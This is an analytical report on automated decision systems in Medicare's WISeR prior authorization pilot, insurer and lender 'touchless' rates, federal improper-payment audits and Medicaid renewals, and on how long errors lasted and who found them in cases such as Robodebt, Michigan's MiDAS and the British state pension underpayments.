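In January 2026 CMS began testing a similar division of labor in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required doctors to get approval in advance. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some knee operations. CMS plans to run it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031.

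Under CMS's WISeR model, a doctor can request approval in advance by sending the patient's records to a technology company that CMS has hired for that state. The company's software compares the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, and the company is supposed to answer within three days. If the doctor doesn't ask in advance, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the aim is "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, discuss it with a clinician at the company, or provide the service anyway and appeal if Medicare won't pay.

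CMS has not explained how thorough the clinician's review must be or published the software's logic. Each company uses its own algorithm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics*, so two patients with the same records could get different decisions in different states.

The companies earn a percentage of the money that Medicare saves through their reviews. CMS argues that several rules keep them from refusing too many requests. They earn nothing on a refusal that a patient or doctor successfully appeals, they are paid only once per patient, and they bear the cost of repeated requests. CMS also audits their decisions, lowers their pay for poor accuracy, and can remove them from the trial.

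The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its internal records and found that a low quality score reduces a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent. A company that would earn $100 for refusing a procedure still gets $90 with the worst score, unless someone successfully appeals the refusal. The threat of removal may be a stronger deterrent, but only if CMS carries it out.

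About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS went ahead on schedule. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes CMS's letters to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter in early February, some for as long as 23 days. The company in Arizona had sent no decision letters by late February. It blamed technical problems and a late start, and said they had not affected its clinical reviews.

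Patients noticed the delays. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer, had been driving two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. On one trip, Curry learned that he now needed approval and had to come back about a month later. The Office of Senator Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who opposes the trial, reported in April that the University of Washington's hospitals were waiting 15 to 20 days for approval decisions and had almost 100 patients waiting for spinal injections.

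Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more than it approved. The count isn't enough to tell how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected they were overused. Some requests probably lacked documents, and doctors may have sent the same request more than once. But CMS told Virtix in March that the company's pattern of denials raised questions. Checking a random sample of the refused requests would be far more informative than the total.

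The trial is small compared with Medicare as a whole. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* concluded that the trial's effect in the first year would probably be modest, because relatively few patients use the services and most of the spending is on one category, skin substitutes for wounds. Planning documents that EFF obtained list cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and a three-week wait for those could do much more harm.

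In May 2026 GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS should have submitted the WISeR trial to Congress as a rule, because the trial substantially affects the rights of doctors and patients. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to reject an attempt to end it. Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that the vote followed party lines. But in June a committee of the Republican-led House had approved a spending bill that would have cut off the trial's money. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that keeps the trial running and expires on December 11, 2026.

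## What touchless rates measure

Companies and agencies often report their touchless rates, which they calculate with this formula:

Touchless rate = cases completed with no staff involvement ÷ all cases counted × 100

An insurer whose computers finish 850 of every 1,000 claims has a touchless rate of 85 percent. Each organization chooses which cases to include and whose involvement counts as a touch, so two rates are rarely comparable. The rate doesn't measure whether the decisions were right. Three large federal audits check decisions, but their published error rates don't separate the cases a computer decided from those a person decided.

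### One insurer with four rates

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims in a month. Its front-end checks return 10,000 as incomplete. Software pays 65,000 and denies 10,000, and employees decide the other 15,000. Employees later correct 3,000 of the software's decisions.

| What the insurer counts | Calculation | Touchless rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments, denials and returns, out of all claims received | 85,000 ÷ 100,000 | 85% |
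| Automatic payments and denials, out of claims decided | 75,000 ÷ 90,000 | 83% |
| Automatic payments and denials that staff did not later correct, out of claims decided | 72,000 ÷ 90,000 | 80% |
| Automatic payments only, out of all claims received | 65,000 ÷ 100,000 | 65% |

OpsDog, which sells performance benchmarks, uses the definition that gives 80 percent here in its *Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*. That definition counts automatic denials the same as automatic payments, so an insurer that automatically denies doubtful claims instead of holding them gets a higher rate. OpsDog treats a higher rate as better.

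OpsDog leaves out automatic decisions that staff later had to fix. This is sensible, but it excludes only the errors that somebody has found. An insurer that calculates January's rate in February has not yet heard most of the appeals. OpsDog also says automatic claims typically contain fewer errors, but gives no data. Even if that is true, the reason may be that the software usually gets the easier claims.

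Counting only decided claims also raises the rate when employees fall behind. If they finish only 5,000 of their 15,000 claims, the rate rises from 83 to 94 percent, although the computers have done no extra work. The refusals that Cigna's doctors signed in batches would not count as touchless under any of the four definitions, because a person formally made each one.

### Upstart's 91 percent

Upstart reported that 91 percent of its loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025. The denominator is loans made, so the rate leaves out applicants the software refused, even if no employee was involved. It also leaves out applicants who gave up after an employee asked them for more documents.

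The numerator includes loans with "no human involvement required by the Company." Work by the borrower, such as finding and uploading a pay slip, doesn't count as involvement, and neither does work by the partner bank's employees.

In the second quarter of 2026, Upstart turned 19.7 percent of its rate inquiries into loans, which gives some idea of how many people the automation rate leaves out. That quarter, 91 percent of loans were again fully automated, which suggests that about 18 percent of inquiries ended in a loan that needed none of the company's staff. About 80 percent of inquiries did not lead to a loan. Some of those people were refused and others presumably disliked the interest rate, but these figures don't show how many were in each group.

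Upstart plans to stop publishing the conversion rate in 2027 because it no longer considers the figure a meaningful guide to its business. Outsiders will then find it harder to relate the automation rate to the number of people who asked for a loan.

The definition has also changed. In 2025 a car loan counted as fully automated if it reached a signed agreement without involving the company's staff. By mid-2026 car loans and home equity loans had to reach only approval, because local rules and outside parties can require a person to act before the money goes out. Personal loans still had to reach funding. The 2025 and 2026 rates are both 91 percent, but they are based on slightly different definitions.

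### Automatic Medicaid renewals

The federal rate for Medicaid uses a broader denominator, everyone whose coverage is due for renewal that month, and a narrower numerator, which counts automatic renewals but not automatic terminations. According to CMS's *May 2026* (2026), a monthly snapshot that also covers the related children's program, states renewed coverage for 48 percent of the 5.7 million people due that month without asking them for anything.

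State rates ranged from 7 percent in Indiana to 82 percent in Connecticut, Nevada and Washington. The table shows what happened to people in five states. The rows do not add up to 100 because they omit people the state found ineligible.

| State | Renewed automatically | Renewed with a form | Lost coverage for procedural reasons | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 82% | 6% | 10% | 1% |
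| Oklahoma | 42% | 17% | 30% | 4% |
| Mississippi | 37% | 48% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Texas | 10% | 50% | 23% | 8% |
| Indiana | 7% | 9% | 46% | 37% |
| All states | 48% | 20% | 15% | 13% |

Oklahoma renewed a larger share of people automatically than Mississippi did, but Mississippi kept far more people covered because many more people there renewed with a form. The rate also depends heavily on which decisions are included in the numerator. Indiana's would be 53 percent instead of 7 if its software closed every procedural case without an employee and Medicaid counted automatic refusals the way medical insurers do.

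A renewal can also be automatic without being touchless. The federal definition depends on whether the agency had to contact the recipient, so a renewal still counts as automatic if a caseworker looks up the recipient's wages and renews the coverage.

States report renewals differently. Some check their data again after sending out a form, and may record the result as a renewal by form. North Carolina leaves out renewals that it should have started but couldn't. CMS warns readers to take such differences into account, so a gap of a few points between two states means little. But it is hard to attribute a gap as large as the one between Indiana and Washington to reporting differences alone.

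Pending cases stay in the Medicaid denominator, so a backlog can't raise the rate as it can for insurers. In North Dakota, the share of renewals still pending rose from 11.2 percent in late 2025 to 24.8 percent in early 2026, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026). Those cases were waiting for an available employee.

### Work that moves to someone else

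A case that needs no employee may still take a lot of time for people outside the organization. A pharmacist phones the insurer about a rejected refill, a doctor's office resubmits a claim with the missing modifier, and a Medicaid recipient fills in a form and looks for proof of her rent. None of this work lowers an insurer's touchless rate, and the resubmitted claim may raise the rate if the insurer counts it as a second automatic decision.

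Medicaid's automatic renewals do reduce this burden. TechTarget described a *Health Affairs* study of an effort to increase them when states resumed renewals after the pandemic. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points, all renewals rose by 7.7 points, and procedural denials fell by 8.3 points. The difference between the first two figures suggests that about two-thirds of the additional automatic renewals saved time for people who would otherwise have kept their coverage by sending in a form. Most of the others probably kept insurance they would have lost.

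### More automation and more errors

A higher touchless rate can come with more mistakes or fewer. In another invented example, an insurer handles 1,000,000 claims a year. Software decides 850,000 and gets 1 percent wrong, while employees decide the other 150,000, which are harder, and get 4 percent wrong. The insurer then automates 100,000 of the harder claims. The software gets 8 percent of those wrong, and the employees get 6 percent of their remaining 50,000 wrong. The touchless rate rises from 85 to 95 percent, and the total number of mistakes rises from 14,500 to 19,500.

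| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided by software | 850,000 | 950,000 |
| Software's errors | 8,500 | 16,500 |
| Claims decided by employees | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Employees' errors | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Touchless rate | 85% | 95% |
| Total errors | 14,500 | 19,500 |

The touchless rate rises by ten points and errors rise by about a third. Comparing the software's accuracy with the employees' would not reveal the problem, because after the change the software is wrong on only 1.7 percent of its claims and the employees on 6 percent of theirs.

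If the employees were as accurate as before on the 50,000 claims they kept, they had been making 3,000 errors on those claims and 3,000 on the 100,000 that were later automated. Their error rate on the automated claims had been 3 percent, compared with the software's 8 percent. The employees' overall error rate rose from 4 to 6 percent only because they no longer handled the easier claims.

The change might still pay for itself. In the insurers' surveys described earlier, an automatic decision cost about $1 and a delayed claim about $4. At those costs, the insurer saves $300,000 but makes 5,000 more errors, a saving of $60 per additional error. An error that costs less than $60 to correct may be worth accepting, but a wrongly refused scan could cost a patient far more, and the insurer might not bear that cost.

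If the software had gotten only 1 percent of the 100,000 claims wrong, total errors would have fallen to 12,500, but the touchless rate would still have been 95 percent. A measure of processing can also rise sharply with little change in the outcome. In securities settlement, for example, timely affirmations rose sharply after 2024, while the rate of failed trades barely changed.

### Three audits of the decisions

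The best way to measure accuracy is to take a random sample of finished cases and decide them again with better information. The US government does this every year for Medicare, Medicaid and food aid.

Traditional Medicare's audit is Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, or CERT. CMS draws a random sample of claims, asks the doctors and hospitals for the medical records, and has reviewers check whether each payment followed the rules on coverage, coding and billing. It then estimates the share of all spending that was improper. The reviewers can find mistakes that the software that processed the claims could not, because the software usually had only the codes on the claim.

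Medicaid's version, Payment Error Rate Measurement (PERM), covers about a third of the states each year. Reviewers examine payments and check whether the state correctly found the patient eligible. The national rate combines three years of reviews, as Van Alstin notes in *CMS releases 'improper payment' data, showing a small rise for Medicare Advantage*. A fault may therefore still affect the national rate well after a state has fixed it.

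For food aid, states regularly select random households that receive benefits, reinvestigate their circumstances, and compare the benefit each household should have received with what the state paid. Federal reviewers recheck some of these cases.

The Medicare rates below come from Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS publishes FY 2025 improper payment figures* (2026), and the Medicaid rates come from TechTarget's *Medicaid improper payments increase, reaching $37.39B*. The food aid rates come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2025, 2026).

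| Program | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 7.66% | 6.55% |
| Medicaid | 5.09% | 6.12% |
| Food aid | 10.93% | 10.62% |

These are percentages of dollars, while touchless rates are percentages of cases. One improper hospital bill for $10,000 counts as much as 100 improper office visits at $100 each. A Medicare error rate of 6.55 percent therefore doesn't mean that contractors decided 6.55 percent of claims wrongly.

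The food aid rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If two households should each get $500 but one gets $600 and the other $400, the error rate is 20 percent, even though the program spent the right total. Grocery Dive reported that USDA described the 2025 errors as more than $10 billion in waste, but an underpayment is a loss to the household rather than the government.

All three rates measure money wrongly paid better than help wrongly refused. The Medicaid audit samples payments, and a person whom a state has mistakenly dropped no longer generates any. The food aid rate covers households that receive benefits, while a separate review covers denials. Low rates in all three programs would therefore not have ruled out the kind of harm that Indiana's and Tennessee's systems caused.

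### Why "improper" does not mean fraud

CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) cautions that improper payments are not a measure of fraud. They also include underpayments and payments with missing records. USDA likewise says that its error rate does not measure fraud. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, attributes the food aid errors to unintentional mistakes by state agencies with outdated technology and too few staff. It has an interest in defending the program, but it agrees with USDA about fraud.

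Insufficient documentation accounted for more than 77 percent of Medicaid's improper payments in 2025, according to Becker's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*. If a state's computer correctly renews a woman's coverage from payroll data but keeps no record of the check, auditors may count payments for her care as improper. Fraudulent payments, meanwhile, may pass the audit if they are backed by convincing forged records.

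CMS attributed the rise in Medicaid's rate to the end of pandemic rules that had suspended many eligibility checks. States had to resume the checks and could again fail to do them properly, so the rise is not good evidence that Medicaid's computers got worse, either.

From fiscal year 2030, a state can face penalties if its Medicaid improper payment rate is above 3 percent, about half the latest national rate. Yet CMS says it is "impossible to accurately compare" individual states' rates, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026). States will also have to pay part of the cost of food aid if their error rates in that program are above 6 percent, as all but ten states' rates were in 2025.

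A state that wants to avoid these penalties could ask recipients for more documents. That might reduce improper payments, but fewer renewals would be automatic, and more eligible people would probably lose coverage over paperwork.

### Comparing automatic and manual decisions

The annual error rates for Medicare, Medicaid and food aid combine automatic and manual decisions. The closest public comparison of the two for benefits is Michigan's review of its fraud findings. A larger share of the findings held up when an investigator had been involved, but the investigators may have had stronger cases from the start.

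The car lender that assigned applications at random avoided this problem. An insurer or agency could do something similar by sending a small random sample of its automatic cases to experienced employees without telling them what the software had decided. Another reviewer could then examine the cases where the employee and the software disagreed. This would cost money and slightly lower the touchless rate, which may be one reason such figures are hard to find.

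### Cost, speed and capacity

The touchless rate is still useful to a manager planning how many people to employ. If each manual claim takes ten minutes, the invented insurer needs 25,000 hours of work a year at a rate of 85 percent and about 8,300 at 95 percent. The same change in the rate has a larger proportional effect on the workload when the rate is high. A fall from 95 to 90 percent doubles the number of claims employees have to handle.

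Automation can also make decisions much faster. In May 2026, New York and Oklahoma decided all of the Medicaid applications they reported under the main income rules in less than 24 hours, while Indiana decided 0.5 percent of its own that quickly. CMS lists automation as one influence on these times, along with staffing and the number of applications. But New York renewed only 28 percent of people automatically that month, so a state that decides applications quickly may still rely heavily on paperwork for renewals.

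Employees' workload can grow even when the automation rate is stable. At Upstart, the rate fell only from 92 to 91 percent between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but the number of loans rose by half, to 558,014. The number that needed the company's employees therefore grew from roughly 30,000 to 50,000. Upstart's spending on verifying borrowers and servicing loans rose by about a third, more slowly than the number of loans.

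## How long errors lasted and who found them

The Bank of New York's failure in 1985 was discovered within a day because money was missing from an account that someone else was watching. Faults that wrongly refused people benefits or charged them with debts usually lasted from several months to several years. The errors that took longest to find were in Britain's state pension, where some went back 35 years, though these came mostly from manual work rather than computers.

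### Eleven failures in order of detection lag

Detection lag here means the time from the first wrong decision to the operator's acknowledgement of the fault. The dates for Britain come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021), except the end date of the review, which comes from the Department for Work and Pensions release *State Pension underpayments*. Some of the other dates are approximate, and the outside warnings are the earliest known.

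| Failure | First wrong decision | First outside warning | Acknowledged (lag) | Fixed or stopped | Discovery channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of New York | Nov. 20, 1985 | Nov. 21, 1985 | Nov. 21, 1985 (1 day) | Nov. 22, 1985 | Federal Reserve's records |
| Equifax scores | Mar. 17, 2022 | None known | By Aug. 2022 (under 5 months) | Apr. 6, 2022 | Unclear; the press made it public |
| Medicaid family renewals, 30 states | Apr. 2023 or earlier | Aug. 30, 2023 | By Sept. 21, 2023 (5 months or more) | Varied by state | Federal regulator |
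| Bank of America's fraud filter | Fall 2020 | By June 2021 | Never admitted | June 2021 | Cardholders' lawsuit |
| Tennessee's missing flags | Spring 2019 | June 2019 | Apr. 2020, in one case (about 1 year) | Apr. 2023 | Appeals and legal aid |
| Indiana's welfare denials | Oct. 2007 | Mar. 2008 | Mar. 2009 (17 months) | From late 2009 | Complaints and a lawsuit |
| Michigan's fraud findings | Oct. 2013 | Apr. 2014 | Aug. 2015 (22 months) | Aug. 2015 | Appeals, legal aid and staff |
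| Michigan's missing penalties | 2020 | 2023 | 2023, in part (about 3 years) | Unknown | State auditors |
| Robodebt | 2015 | By end of 2016 | Nov. 2019 (over 4 years) | June 2020 | Appeals, press and a lawsuit |
| Wells Fargo's fee error | Apr. 2010 | None known | Aug. 2018 (8 years) | Oct. 2015; related errors Apr. 2018 | The bank's own disclosure |
| British state pensions | 1985 | Jan. 2020 | Aug. 2020 (35 years) | Review ran to Mar. 2025 | A former minister, a journalist and pensioners |

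The table leaves out Cigna and UnitedHealth because they deny that their systems were at fault. It also leaves out the errors in Colorado, Texas and Arkansas because their dates are too uncertain.

The table includes only known cases, so it leaves out faults that nobody has found, which may be the ones that last longest. It also can't yet include a fault that began in 2022 and takes ten years to surface, so recent faults seem to be found sooner than they really are. For both reasons, the table doesn't show how long faults typically last before someone finds them.

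The British and Michigan errors lasted for different reasons. In Britain, almost all of the 35 years passed before anyone outside the department raised the problem, and the department confirmed it about seven months later. In Michigan, a judge blamed a "glitch" in the computer system after seven months, but the agency kept using the system to accuse people for another 15 months. Better detection would have helped the British pensioners most, whereas Michigan's agency had much of the information it needed and did not act on it.

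### Missing money and missing records

A settlement fault tends to surface quickly because two organizations keep records of the same transaction and one of them is short of money or securities. When a computer wrongly refuses a person, she has no record of her own to check against the agency's. She doesn't know how the agency did its calculation, and the agency's accounts still balance because it has spent less. The notice may not explain the decision either. Michigan's notices did not give the reason for the fraud finding, and some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy.

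Even in banking, however, discovery within hours is far from normal. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 700,000 losses from mistakes, fraud, system failures and similar events at 74 large banks between 2002 and 2017. The banks took an average of 251 days to discover them. The average was 77 days for technology failures, 254 for errors in processing transactions and 566 for improper business practices, such as misselling. A few very slow discoveries could have raised these averages a lot. Still, a bond's failure to arrive at a clearing bank is clearly an easy error to discover.

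The 77-day figure covers breakdowns, which staff notice because their work stops, so it doesn't show that computer faults in general are easier to find than other mistakes. Wells Fargo's tool, by contrast, kept running and produced plausible answers. The study also includes only events that cost a bank at least €20,000, so it would leave out an error at a customer's expense unless the bank ended up paying for it.

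### Ten appeals or a random check

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and one faulty rule makes 2 percent of them, or 200, wrong. If 5 percent of the people affected appeal, the agency receives ten appeals caused by the rule. If people also appeal 1 percent of the 9,800 correct decisions, those ten are mixed in with 98 others. Divided among 20 hearing officers, that is about one case caused by the faulty rule every two months for each officer. An officer can correct each one without suspecting that they share a cause.

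Suppose the agency also picks 300 of the month's decisions at random and works them out again from the original facts. The sample should contain about six wrong decisions. The chance that it contains none is 0.98 to the power 300, or about 0.2 percent.

The sample turns up six errors and the appeals turn up ten, but one team sees all six and knows they came from 300 cases. The team can therefore estimate that about 200 decisions a month are wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 70 to 430. It can't make such an estimate from the appeals, because nobody knows what share of the people affected complained. In Michigan that share seems to have been small. Nobody had appealed any of the fraud findings in the agency's final review, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), and the cases already resolved on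 appeal made up only about 7 percent of the total.

Random checks often miss rare errors. If a faulty rule gets only one decision in 1,000 wrong, a random sample of 300 decisions will include none of the errors about 74 percent of the time, and a determined complainant may be more likely to expose the fault. Checkers also have to re-examine the facts of each case. Michigan's employees followed the same logic trees as the computer, so if they had rechecked a sample in the usual way, they would have repeated the computer's mistakes.

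### Seeing an error without seeing the cause

Someone who finds an error still has to recognize that other cases share its cause. Government Technology described appeal rulings by at least five Michigan judges between April 2014 and January 2015. Each ruling settled only one person's case, overturning a decision made when records were missing or MiDAS, the state's computer system, could not read them. One judge wrote that the agency had issued a fraud notice in error because of the system's "inability to read fact-finding information."

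Lawyers with many similar clients were better placed to see the pattern. Steve Gray, who ran a free legal clinic at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had noticed a big rise in fraud cases around the time the new system started. FOX 17's *Unemployment fraud investigation* (2015) reported that he and another professor asked federal authorities to step in in June 2015.

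Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* describes a woman who was baffled when the state billed her for more than $11,000. Her lawyer, David Blanchard, who had ten years of experience in such cases, recognized the cause from her file. She had started a job on Valentine's Day, but the computer had averaged her pay over the whole quarter.

Australia's tribunal ruled against Robodebt's averaging many more times, with little effect. Kyrou (2024) counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaged income, and about 114 that accepted it, in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish the decisions, so applicants could not learn that others had won.

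The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). If that number was typical, the 431 rulings were about one in 200. That made them easier to miss, but the department's lawyers reviewed many of them and found no legal error to appeal. In May 2018, one recommendation was not to challenge a ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena."

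The bill that created a replacement tribunal, which opened in October 2024, required the tribunal to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and its president to tell ministers about systemic problems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies and found that none had a public plan for learning from the tribunal's rulings. They made especially little use of cases they settled before a ruling. In October 2024, the social services department also announced that it would review another group of debts using its own reading of the law, despite a tribunal decision that cast doubt on its method.

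### What each channel misses

Reconciliation is fast and doesn't depend on anyone feeling wronged, but it finds only disagreements between two records. It can't detect a mistake that appears in both, or a refusal that only the agency recorded.

People know their own circumstances, so their complaints can arrive almost immediately. But the employee who answers the phone usually deals with one caller at a time. In Tennessee, a call center worker told DiJuana Davis to reapply when the real problem was that the state had merged her family with another. An agency could search its complaints for repeated problems, but City A.M.'s *State pension scandal* reports that Britain's pensions department had no way to do this.

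An appeal adds a decision by somebody who can examine the evidence and order a correction. It also requires more of the person affected, who has to understand the notice, meet a deadline and perhaps pay a lawyer. One Michigan man won after hiring an attorney with $2,000 he had set aside for his taxes.

Legal aid lawyers can compare their clients' cases and, if they sue, force an agency to hand over records. This is how the coding errors in Arkansas were found. But legal aid organizations are small and see only the people who reach them.

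Auditors can demand records without waiting for a victim to complain. They are the most likely to find errors that favor the recipient, such as the fraud penalties that Michigan failed to charge, because hardly anyone complains about those. But audits may come late, as with the two state audits that criticized Michigan's automatic fraud findings. Both came out in 2016, after the agency had stopped making findings automatically. An audit that samples payments, as Medicaid's does, also misses people who wrongly receive nothing.

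Journalists can connect the cases of people who don't know each other and make a problem embarrassing to ignore. Michigan denied that it had wrongly moved disabled people into a limited Medicaid plan until reporters presented a lobbyist's email about it. But reporters need a lead and a story that readers will follow, and they may have neither when thousands of people each receive a benefit that is slightly too low.

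Insiders often know about errors first. Government lawyers advised in December 2014, before Robodebt began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Michigan's policy head said he had advised against the fraud rules, but neither warning stopped the system it concerned. In 2015, Michigan's agency director did turn off the automatic findings after staff told her there were too many, but the clinic, the judges and the press had also raised the problem by then, so it is hard to say how much the staff's warning achieved by itself.

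### The British state pension

If automation were the main reason that errors last, they should not last as long in manual systems. The British state pension is a useful test because it involved little automation. Under the rules for people who reached pension age before April 2016, a married woman with a short work record could receive more once her husband reached pension age. Widows could inherit part of a husband's entitlement, and some people were due an increase at 80.

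In many of these cases, a caseworker had to set a reminder by hand and somebody had to act on it later. Caseworkers sometimes forgot to set the reminder, and others went unanswered because managers gave new claims priority. The National Audit Office found that staff had to consult at least three computer systems and apply rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. After the department centralized the work, different teams handled different parts of a claim and nobody was responsible for the whole award.

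The department's checks missed the problem. From 2009 its quality checks covered recent events, such as a change of address, but not whether the whole payment was right. Its annual sampling was aimed at the largest losses of money. The department later estimated the arrears at £1,053 million, an average of £8,900 for each person affected. Spread evenly over 35 years, the total is about £30 million a year, or £2.40 for each of the country's 12.4 million state pensioners, which would hardly register in a national error rate.

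Counting the people affected instead of the pounds would have worked better. The errors affected about 0.9 percent of the people still on the older pension, so if the department had fully recalculated 300 of those pensions chosen at random, it would have had about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one error. Even then, a checker who found one or two might have blamed them on a clerk's carelessness.

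Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at This is Money, began sending examples to the department in January 2020. In May they published their own estimate of the underpayments. The department confirmed a significant problem in August, after scanning its computer records for people who might be affected. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee later said that the official investigation would probably not have happened without them.

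Automation therefore doesn't always make errors last longer. A pensioner who doesn't know what her husband's record entitles her to is in much the same position whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake. The auditors even suggested that the department consider automating more of the work. The 35-year figure overstates the contrast a little, because it is counted from the earliest underpayment found so far, and the errors were many separate lapses rather than one continuous fault.

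Automation probably increases the damage done while an error lasts. Michigan made about 44,000 fraud findings that it later reversed, or 2,000 for each month the automatic system ran. The British review eventually found about 131,000 underpayments, or roughly 310 for each month since 1985. The two programs differ too much for this comparison to measure automation's effect fairly, but one would expect a higher rate when a computer can repeat a mistake without a clerk's involvement.

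### Studies of how problems come to light

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is the closest thing to a systematic study of failed government systems. It identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, canceled or banned. Of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, 17 involved critical press coverage, 18 involved a government review or legal challenge, and many involved both.

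These figures probably overstate the importance of the press, because the researchers found some of their cases by searching news reports. About half of the 61 cases involved policing or justice, including many bans on facial recognition. The researchers also studied why governments gave up systems, and an agency may know about a fault for years before giving up a system.

Fraud investigators have much better data on discovery. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organizations they worked for. The table shows some of the ways these frauds were discovered.

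| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |

Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips and customers 21 percent. Reconciliation and automated monitoring caught frauds sooner than tips did, possibly because they catch the kinds that are easier to find, but together they caught less than a fifth as many. Because thieves try to avoid detection, the durations of their frauds can't be applied to software errors. Still, the high share of frauds caught through tips suggests that an organization should make it easy for employees and customers to report anything that looks wrong.

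None of these studies traces errors in benefits or insurance decisions from the first wrong decision to the discovery of the fault. An agency could collect that information by recording, for every fault it corrects, when the fault began and who first reported it.

### What it cost to put things right

The Bank of New York fixed its fault in two days and paid about $5 million in interest. Correcting Robodebt cost far more. In the 2020 settlement, the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*. Further compensation followed. The government had no right to the A$751 million, so the interest and compensation better measure what the mistake cost it.

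Delay can also take away people's right to compensation. Carr's (2024) *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that Michigan's $20 million settlement won final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. A 2019 court ruling had limited the case to people whose money the state first took on or after March 9, 2015, almost a year and a half after the system started. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, that left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. Most eligible people therefore received nothing, and the settlement averages about $6,200 per claimant before any legal fees.

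To find the people affected, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) planned to assign 544 staff to review about 400,000 cases by the end of 2023, at a cost of £24.3 million, or about £61 a case. DWP reported that it had identified 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million by March 2025. By then it had reviewed 877,508 cases, more than twice as many as planned, so the final staff cost was probably higher too. The auditors found that employees had made new mistakes while correcting the old ones. DWP normally deleted records four years after a pensioner or spouse died, and there were more than 15,000 underpaid people it did not expect to trace or pay.

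A second British pension error was even harder to correct. The government had failed to record credits for some parents who stayed at home with children, and many of them had to apply to have the credits restored. The department had estimated that about 194,000 people could be due a correction and set aside £1.1 billion, according to Financial Reporter's *Government failing to reach 'vast majority' of mothers*. By March 2025 it had found 12,379 underpayments, about one for every 16 people in its estimate, and paid £104 million.
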